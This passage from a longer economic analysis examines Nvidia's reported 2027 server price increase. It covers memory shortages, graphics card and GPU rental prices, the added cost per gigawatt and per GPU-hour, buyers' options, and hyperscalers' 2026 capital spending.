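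Press reports put the increases for general-purpose servers from Dell, HPE and Lenovo at around 15%. Most of these machines contain no Nvidia GPU, so Nvidia's market power can't be the reason. Memory and CPUs are both scarce in these servers. The venture investor Tunguz cites Intel's report that the average selling price of its server CPUs rose 27% in a year while unit sales fell.

From the first half of 2026, some cloud companies and server makers replaced 96 and 128 GB memory modules with 32 and 64 GB ones, according to 衡宇. As with the Vera Rubin racks, the average price of a server can therefore rise more slowly than the price of a server whose configuration stays the same.

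### The increase of 2025

Nvidia hardware prices also rose in May 2025, before the memory shortage. *Nvidia reportedly raises GPU prices by 10-15% as manufacturing costs surge*, from Tom's Hardware, drew on a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had raised the official prices of nearly all its products. Gaming cards went up by 5–10%. Nvidia also charged more for the H200 and B200, its main data centre GPUs at the time, and server makers raised their prices by up to 15%.

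DigiTimes' supply chain sources blamed the higher prices on US tariffs and the move of some Blackwell production to TSMC's US plant, where materials, production and logistics cost more. Nvidia also faced a $5.5 billion charge from export restrictions on its H20 chip for China, and DigiTimes described the price increases as a way to keep profits stable.

Like the reports of August 2026, this report relied on unnamed sources and gave no base price. But if it is right, Nvidia's customers had accepted an increase of about the same size a year and a half earlier, for entirely different reasons. The size of the 2027 increase is therefore weak evidence that memory caused it.

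### Graphics cards

Graphics cards for PCs are a useful comparison because their prices are public and AMD and Intel sell them too. Nvidia and AMD supply card makers such as Asus and MSI with the GPU and its GDDR memory, a fast kind of DRAM, as a bundle, much as Nvidia sells server GPUs with HBM.

Khan reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Prices Are Lower Than AMD* that Nvidia had told card makers on 16 January 2026 that the bundled memory would cost more. AMD had done the same, and its memory prices were higher than Nvidia's. Neither company changed its recommended retail prices. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year* that Nvidia had raised prices again by up to 30%, on many more models than in May.

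Retail graphics card prices jumped in August. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* took the median price of each card's listings at the US retailer Newegg. TechSpot (2026) instead looked for the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries.

| Card (memory) | Newegg median, June to August | Cheapest in the US, July to August | Cheapest, ten-country average |
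|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 (8 GB) | +27% | +32% | +23% |
| RTX 5060 Ti (8 GB) | +13% | +39% | +24% |
| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | +39% | +28% | +22% |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | +36% | +33% | +20% |
| RTX 5070 Ti (16 GB) | 0% | +9% | +17% |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | +3% | +24% | +15% |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | +9% | +23% | +20% |

Some cards appear to have escaped the increase in the Newegg column, but not in the other two. A median depends on which cards are listed as well as on their prices. If a shop lists five versions of a card at $600, $620, $660, $900 and $950, the median is $660. If the two cheapest sell out, the median rises 36% to $900, although no price has changed. The median also counts each listing equally, however many cards sell at that price, and listed prices include the margins of the card maker and the shop. With TechSpot's method, by contrast, a single shop's special offer can determine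 the price recorded for a whole country.

### How much of the card increase is memory

Card makers' own price lists avoid some of these problems. MSI raised one RTX 5080 for its Chinese distributors from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan, or 20%, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). Notebookcheck listed Asus's increases for whole groups of cards in August:

| Asus card | Memory | Price increase |
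|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB | 8 GB | $96–104 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 16 GB | $148 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $148 |
| RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $222–252 |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti have the same GPU and differ mainly in memory. The price of the 16 GB version rose by $44–52 more than that of the 8 GB version, which suggests that Asus charged about $6 for each extra gigabyte. At that rate, memory explains roughly $96 of the increase on every 16 GB card. That leaves about $50 unexplained on the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and $126–156 on the two more expensive models. Asus or Nvidia therefore seems to have raised prices partly in proportion to what a card already cost, as a company does to protect a percentage margin. These estimates are rough because they rely on one company's price list and the more expensive cards may use faster, more expensive memory.

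According to TechSpot, US retail prices give more support to the memory explanation. By August, the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti each cost about $300 more than at launch, while the two 8 GB cards cost about $120 to $150 more. TechSpot had earlier estimated that if memory prices tripled, a 16 GB card would cost at least $250 more. However, the RTX 5080, which also has 16 GB, had gone up by $550.

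Nvidia's own store is the nearest thing to a price set by Nvidia alone. The RTX PRO 6000, a card for professional workstations with 96 GB of memory, cost about $8,565 in early 2025, $13,250 in June 2026 and $16,000 in August, according to 衡宇. The last step was 21%, or

$2,750 ÷ 96 GB = $28.65 per GB.

Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM in that quarter at $15.20 per gigabyte. For each gigabyte of its memory, the card's price rose in two months by almost twice the full price of an average gigabyte of DRAM. The card's GDDR7 memory is more expensive than average DRAM, but it would have to cost far more to explain the whole increase. Nvidia very probably earned a margin on the added memory cost, or raised the price because customers would pay it. AI developers can also use the card, so demand for it may be closer to demand for servers than to demand for gaming cards.

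### Nvidia compared with AMD and Intel

AMD's data centre GPUs would be the best comparison for the increase in Nvidia's server prices, but there appears to be no public price series for them. A price for AMD's rack would also be hard to compare with Nvidia's, because the companies that assemble AMD's rack buy about half of the DRAM themselves.

Between July and August, TechSpot's graphics card prices across ten countries rose by 19% for Nvidia's GeForce cards, 11% for AMD's Radeon cards, and about 12% and 7% for Intel's two Arc cards. Intel's share of this market is too small for it to dictate prices, so a shared cause such as memory prices must account for much of the rise.

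The 8-point gap between Nvidia and AMD in August could reflect Nvidia's stronger position, but TechSpot also points to Radeon cards' older GDDR6 memory and AMD's different margins. By the end of October, cards of all makes cost 35% more than three months earlier and Radeon prices were catching up, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). AMD may have passed on its costs later, so some of the August gap was probably due to timing.

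Card prices also followed memory prices with a delay. They rose by an average of 15% between November 2025 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but hardly moved in the spring, although DRAM contract prices were still rising steeply. TechSpot found that the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, for example, rose only 2% in price between April and July. The large increases came in August, when the rise in contract prices had already slowed. Older stock and longer contracts probably explain the delay. A rise in server prices in early 2027, after most of the increase in DRAM prices, would fit the same pattern.

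In *Whether it's Black Friday or a CEO scandal*, James (2026) noted in mid-November that Nvidia's graphics cards were not getting cheaper even as its shares fell sharply.

### Rented GPUs

Rental prices show what customers will pay to use a GPU, regardless of what it cost to build. Two firms, Ornn and SemiAnalysis, publish rental prices for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. Ornn publishes hourly prices from its GPU rental platform. SemiAnalysis combines a weighted average of prices from large and small cloud companies, marketplaces and resellers with surveys of contract prices, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

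| B200, price per GPU-hour in 2026 | Ornn | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | |
| Mid-April | $4.95 | |
| Early September | $6.38 | $5.52 |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 |

The spring figures are from Tunguz, and the later ones are from InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. According to Ornn's figures, the rent almost quadrupled in nine months. In the last three months it rose by 40%, twice as much as SemiAnalysis' index, which probably moves more slowly because it includes contract prices.

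Memory costs can't have caused most of this directly. A B200 that was already running in March contained the same memory in December, and its owner had already paid for it. Tunguz found that the jumps in spring coincided with the release of new AI models, which suggests that demand drove them. Expensive memory may still have contributed indirectly, because the cloud operators that delayed projects in January left fewer GPUs to rent.

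The rent for an H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, is even clearer evidence of scarcity. It rose by nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), although older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Some analysts attributed the rise to tighter credit, presumably because companies that can't finance new servers rent old ones instead. Whatever the cause, customers paid much more for hardware whose production cost had not changed, so Nvidia could reasonably conclude that they would accept higher server prices too.

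GPU rents are a less reliable sign of demand for AI itself. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions during the year. Tokens are the units of text by which AI developers charge for their models.

Parts of the rental market weakened in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Rents under multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks, according to a summary of its reporting in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The head of Featherless AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, said he had obtained three- to five-year contracts for B200 and B300 chips at 20% below October's average rent. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters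 from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12, though Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train AI models were still rising.

财联社 gives two main reasons. New US export controls had left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market, and higher financing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced what AI companies could use. Brokers told The Information in early December that some AI start-ups were also trying to rent out servers they did not need.

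The firms that publish rental prices recorded a much smaller fall. Ornn's hourly B200 price dropped by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, which Ornn's head of markets called a one-off effect of the new rules. The head of research at Silicon Data, another price publisher, had found no evidence of weaker demand. The chief executive of one small cloud company estimated that the export rules might return about one gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, which he considered too little to cause a glut.

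Both accounts can be right because they describe different contracts. Hourly rents depend on how many GPUs are free today, but a five-year price can fall while those rents are still high because it depends on what people expect to earn from GPUs until 2031. The reported fall of 30–40% also covers only some chips and relies on individual deals, while the indexes average many offers. SpaceX's reduced price was still above both B200 indexes.

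Multi-year rents matter more for the server increase, because a cloud company that buys a rack has to recover its cost over several years. If those rents stay low, some buyers will resist paying 17% more, and Nvidia or the builders may have to give discounts regardless of memory prices. By early December there were no reports of such discounts.

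## Calculations of the effect on data centres and AI computing

The Information estimates that the price rise would add at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. According to Le Fil IA's summary, this estimate is based on current system prices. The summary doesn't give the calculation, but the power draw and price of a rack are enough to reconstruct it.

### The cost of a gigawatt

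A whole GB300 rack draws 1.3 to 1.4 times as much power as its GPUs. If the same ratio holds for Vera Rubin, whose GPUs need up to 166 kilowatts, a rack draws 217 to 230 kilowatts. Another 10% for cooling and losses in the power supply, which is an assumption, brings the total to roughly 240 to 250. At 250 kilowatts, a gigawatt is enough for 4,000 racks. If each costs $7 million, the increase is

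4,000 × $7 million × 17% = $4.76 billion.

Other reasonable assumptions give similar results:

| Racks in a one-gigawatt data centre | Number | Cost before | 17% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin at $7.0 million, 250 kW with cooling | 4,000 | $28.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| The same at Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million | 4,000 | $31.2 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Vera Rubin at $7.0 million, 230 kW, cooling not counted in the gigawatt | 4,348 | $30.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
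| GB300 at $4.0 million, 154 kW with cooling | 6,494 | $25.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The totals for the two generations are similar because a GB300 rack costs about half as much but also needs much less power, so more racks can run on the same supply. The third row matters because some companies announce gigawatt figures that cover all the power a site can draw, while others count only the power that reaches the computers.

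The $5 billion is therefore about right for a 17% increase. With a 15% increase, the first row would give $4.2 billion. An operator that runs its GPUs at a lower power setting can install more racks, so it would pay more in total. The rows exclude storage servers and the network between racks, which may also become more expensive.

Hyperscalers' accounts give a rough idea of the whole site's cost. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centres, according to the earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If $28 billion of racks make up 65% of a site's cost, the site costs $43 billion. Microsoft spends about three quarters of its investment on short-lived equipment, which would imply $37 billion. The server price increase then adds 11–13% to the cost of the whole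 site.

Both totals are probably too low. They exclude networking outside the racks, and Google fills many of its data centres with its own chips. Microsoft also rents some of its buildings under leases that don't count as capital expenditure. A more expensive site would reduce the percentage but not the $5 billion.

### The cost of a GPU-hour

The $1.19 million increase on a $7 million rack is about $16,500 per GPU. A GPU that runs 80% of the time for five years provides 35,040 hours of computing, so the increase is $0.47 per hour. Each GPU's share of the rack price rises from $2.77 to $3.25 per hour.

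The result depends on how long the GPU stays in service and how much of that time customers use it:

| Years in service | 60% use | 80% use | 95% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.05 | $0.79 | $0.66 |
| 4 | $0.79 | $0.59 | $0.50 |
| 5 | $0.63 | $0.47 | $0.40 |
| 6 | $0.52 | $0.39 | $0.33 |

Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. A start-up that rents out GPUs to a few customers might plan for four years and 60% use, so the same price increase would cost it twice as much per hour.

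The table leaves out interest. If a buyer borrows the extra $16,500 and repays it in equal instalments over five years, the increase costs $0.54 per hour at 5% interest and $0.65 at 12%, assuming 80% use.

The total cost of a GPU-hour rises by less than 17%, because the building and electricity costs stay the same. A GPU's share of a 250-kilowatt rack is about 3.5 kilowatts, which costs $0.28 per hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the building and power equipment cost $15 billion per gigawatt and last 20 years, they add $0.37 per hour. Excluding interest and staff, the total is then $3.42, and the higher rack price raises it by 14%.

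In early December, even the lower of the two published rental prices for the older B200 was almost twice the $3.42, so a cloud company could absorb $0.47 and still make money. It may instead be able to pass that cost on to customers. The Next Web reported in August that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had already raised its GPU prices by 20%.

### Higher prices and faster chips

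AI computing can still become cheaper when racks become more expensive, if each new generation is fast enough. At Morgan Stanley's May prices, a Vera Rubin rack costs 1.95 times as much as a GB300 rack. The table compares a Vera Rubin rack with a GB300 rack bought at the old price, using three possible speed gains because the gain depends on the workload.

| Speed of a Vera Rubin rack compared with GB300 | Work per dollar, old price | Work per dollar, 17% higher price |
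|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +2% | −12% |
| 3 times | +54% | +31% |
| 5 times | +156% | +119% |

For a workload that runs three times as fast on the new rack, the price increase cancels a little over a third of one generation's progress. If generations are a year apart, buyers lose four or five months of progress. For a workload that only doubles in speed, the increase makes the new rack a worse purchase than the old one was in 2026, though buyers in 2027 can't get the old rack at its 2026 price.

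Many operators are also short of power, which favours the newer Vera Rubin rack regardless of price. A gigawatt supports about 6,500 GB300 racks or 4,000 Vera Rubin racks. If each Vera Rubin rack does three times the work of a GB300 rack, the site does 85% more work in total. An operator that has waited years for a grid connection will probably pay 17% more to get more computing from the same power.

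Software can affect the cost of computing more than rack prices do. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Even a tenth of that improvement would outweigh the price increase. However, this is Meta's forecast for its own product, and the improvement is measured from an agent that Meta called "very compute-intensive to run".

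### What buyers can do

The simplest way to avoid the increase is to take delivery before it starts, even if the racks then stand idle. An unused $7 million rack with a five-year life loses about $117,000 of its value each month, and interest at 10% adds $58,000. Together, these would take almost seven months to cancel out the $1.19 million saved. Buying early would therefore save most customers money, but few can do it while supply is short. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose data centres are ready, so buyers that plan to store their racks are served last.

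According to Channel Insider, operators must choose between expanding at higher cost and slowing their projects until hardware and memory become cheaper. At a rent of $5 per hour and 80% use, a GPU brings in about $35,000 a year, twice the price increase. An operator that waits a year doesn't lose all of this, since its GPU will also retire a year later. But rents normally fall as chips age, and an empty building still costs money. Waiting makes sense mainly for buyers that expect rents to fall soon or have no customers yet.

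Buyers that accept half the CPU memory save about $1.0 million per rack at Morgan Stanley's prices, which offsets most of the increase. However, Nvidia may already have decided to halve the memory for them, and the saving does not help a customer that has to buy extra racks to store long conversations.

Buying the CPU modules directly could save about as much, on Morgan Stanley's figures. Nvidia would have to agree, and the buyer would need its own memory contract, as some American cloud companies already have. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, partly for technical infrastructure and inventory, so it is at least used to buying on this scale. A small cloud company that asked Samsung for a few thousand modules during a shortage would probably pay more than Nvidia does.

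Keeping equipment longer is cheaper than any of these. A rack that stays in service for six years instead of five costs a sixth less per year. After the increase, its yearly cost would be

1.17 × 5/6 = 97.5%

of what a five-year rack cost before. One more year of use therefore offsets the whole increase, as long as customers still want the rack in its sixth year. The rise in H100 rents suggests that they might. The drawback is again power. An old rack takes up electricity and floor space that a faster one could use, so a long service life suits operators with spare capacity better than those waiting for a grid connection.

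Finally, operators can get more work out of the GPUs they have. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said engineering work that freed up GPUs, CPUs and storage accounted for part of the growth of Azure, the company's cloud business, in the quarter to September, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Hyperscalers have large engineering teams for this work, which most companies that own a few racks lack.

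### In-house chips and AMD

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all design their own AI chips. The price increase makes these chips more attractive, but switching to them doesn't solve the memory problem. Ford and King noted in their Bloomberg report, carried by Fortune, that the four companies' progress towards independence depends on supply from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. AMD depends on the same three suppliers.

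A hyperscaler that uses its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's margin on the memory. Suppose it can build a rack for $3 million with as much memory as a $7 million Vera Rubin rack. TrendForce's forecasts imply that this memory will cost roughly $0.5 million more by early 2027. The in-house rack would then cost $3.5 million and the Nvidia rack $8.19 million. Both increases are about 17%, but the gap between the two racks grows from $4.0 million to $4.7 million. The hypothetical $3 million excludes the cost of designing the chip, which a company recovers only if it builds very large numbers.

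Amazon appears to be furthest along in getting outside customers to use its own chips, which include Trainium, for AI, and Graviton, an ordinary CPU. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the October earnings call, the two chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, and customers' revenue commitments for them had grown more than twentyfold in a year. The saving is Amazon's own estimate, presumably compared with what customers would have paid for other chips.

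Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That is about 2.25 million a year. AWS is due to deploy two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, or about one million a year. More than half of the AI chips Amazon installs may therefore be its own, unless those two million come on top of earlier orders. Its own chips' share of computing power could be quite different, because one Trainium chip is not equivalent to one Rubin GPU.

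Amazon's and Google's AI chips can offer other buyers little help in early 2027. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS only at the end of that year. Google has begun to sell systems with its TPU, and it spent cash on inventory for them in the third quarter. Customers that switch to either chip, or to AMD's, also have to adapt and test software written for Nvidia's GPUs.

The assemblers of AMD's rack buy about half of its DRAM themselves, so their customers are more directly exposed to the memory market than Nvidia's are. This could make the AMD rack cheaper for buyers that already have a good memory contract and more expensive for those that don't.

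The risk to Nvidia lies mostly beyond 2027. A hyperscaler can't design a new chip in response to a price notice from August, but it can order more of the chip it already has, if the memory makers and TSMC have capacity left. A higher Nvidia price also makes it easier to justify the next in-house design.

### Large and small buyers

If Nvidia charges every customer the same, large and small buyers will differ in how they can respond to the increase. A hyperscaler can spread it over a longer service life, borrow cheaply and shift some work to its own chips. It also has customers who have committed to pay for computing. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Microsoft bears the higher cost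 of the servers it has yet to buy if that contract fixes a price per GPU-hour, but Anthropic may get fewer hours for its money if the contract fixes only the total.

Smaller cloud companies often depend on a few such contracts. A company that agreed to rent out its GPUs for five years at $4.00 per hour, and expected costs of $3.42, would have earned $0.58 per hour before interest and staff. If it has to pay the new price for its racks, it earns $0.11. It can raise its own prices only for customers whose contracts allow it or have expired. Nvidia's offer to rent unsold capacity protects some of these companies if they can't find enough customers, but it doesn't offset the higher price of the racks.

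Businesses that want to own a few racks mostly buy through resellers. Channel Insider expected these resellers to need larger hardware budgets and new quotations for their customers, or to look at other chips and configurations. Businesses can also leave the buying decision to a cloud company and rent from it while they wait for prices to settle.

Publicly funded projects have the least room to adjust. The European Union has committed about €20 billion to a set of large AI data centres that it calls gigafactories, and a French consortium has bid $10 billion for one site, according to The Next Web, which noted that bidders had based their plans on the previous year's hardware prices. If 65% of the $10 billion goes to racks at $7 million each, the French site gets 929 racks, or about 67,000 GPUs. At the new price it gets 794 racks, or about 57,000. (Despite the name, such a site would need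 less than a quarter of a gigawatt.)

The loss of 10,000 GPUs assumes that the budget is fixed and the site buys everything in 2027. Construction takes time, and TrendForce expects DRAM prices to fall in 2028, so a late start could be an advantage. If the budget was set before the memory shortage, however, the project must also cover earlier price increases.

### What hyperscalers said about their budgets

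Hyperscalers' plans show whether higher prices lead them to spend more or buy less. The usual measure is capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings. Fitzgerald compiled the four largest companies' forecasts for calendar year 2026:

| Forecast for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
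| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their budgets rose by about $90 billion between January and July, when memory prices were rising fastest, and hardly changed after the August notices. This is weak evidence of how they reacted to the notices, since the new prices apply to systems shipped in 2027.

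Only Microsoft has given a figure for higher component costs. In April, Hood expected the company to invest about $190 billion in 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. Those prices raised the cost of the plan by about 15%, from $165 billion. She said the effect was greater for short-lived assets, which are mostly servers. Short-lived assets made up roughly two thirds of the spending, or $127 billion. If they accounted for the whole $25 billion, Microsoft was paying about a quarter more for the same equipment well before Nvidia's 2027 increase. Hood did not say which earlier prices she was using for comparison.

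An accounting change and supplier delays, rather than these costs, led to the later reductions in Microsoft's forecast. In July, Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, this means that fewer of its future leases count as capital expenditure, which lowered the forecast to $175 billion. Hood said that the investment plans were otherwise unchanged. In October, Microsoft cut the forecast to $170 billion because of delays at other companies that supply it with computing capacity. Some of that capacity will arrive in the second half of the fiscal year, starting in January 2027, so any Nvidia servers that haven't shipped yet could fall under the new prices.

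In October, Hood mentioned component costs only briefly. According to 第一财经, about three quarters of the quarter's $45.2 billion in spending went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and this included higher memory and storage costs. That is about $34 billion, up from $27 billion in the previous quarter. Higher prices must account for some of the increase, but she gave no breakdown.

The companies indicated the direction of their 2027 spending but gave no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Hood said in July that Microsoft's spending would grow in the fiscal year to June 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely. According to a September headline in 第一财经, Morgan Stanley forecast that cloud companies worldwide would spend $1.2 trillion, more than half of it on memory and storage.

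A trillion dollars would be 37% more than the midpoint of the 2026 forecasts. If two thirds of the money goes to servers and all servers become 17% more expensive, higher prices would account for about 11 percentage points of that increase, and the companies would still buy about 23% more. Hyperscalers therefore seem set to raise their budgets by more than they need to cover the higher prices, although their purchases will grow less than their spending.

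The four companies are becoming less able to keep doing this. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September. Google's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly because of a European Commission fine and the TPU inventory. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, and D'Innocenzio reported that its shares fell 7% after the results as investors worried about how much cash it was using. Jassy responded on the call, "We can fund this plan." Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027.

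Shin Joong-ho, head of research at the South Korean broker LS Securities, warned in August that even major technology companies might struggle to keep investing at the same pace if costs kept rising, according to Channel Insider. Two months later, none of the four had announced an investment cut because of prices. Hood said demand still exceeded supply, and Jassy said customers were taking Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as it could be installed. As long as that continues, a hyperscaler loses more by leaving a data centre empty than by paying 17% more to fill it. If demand weakens, the companies can cut their 2027 plans quickly, because they have not yet publicly committed to a figure.
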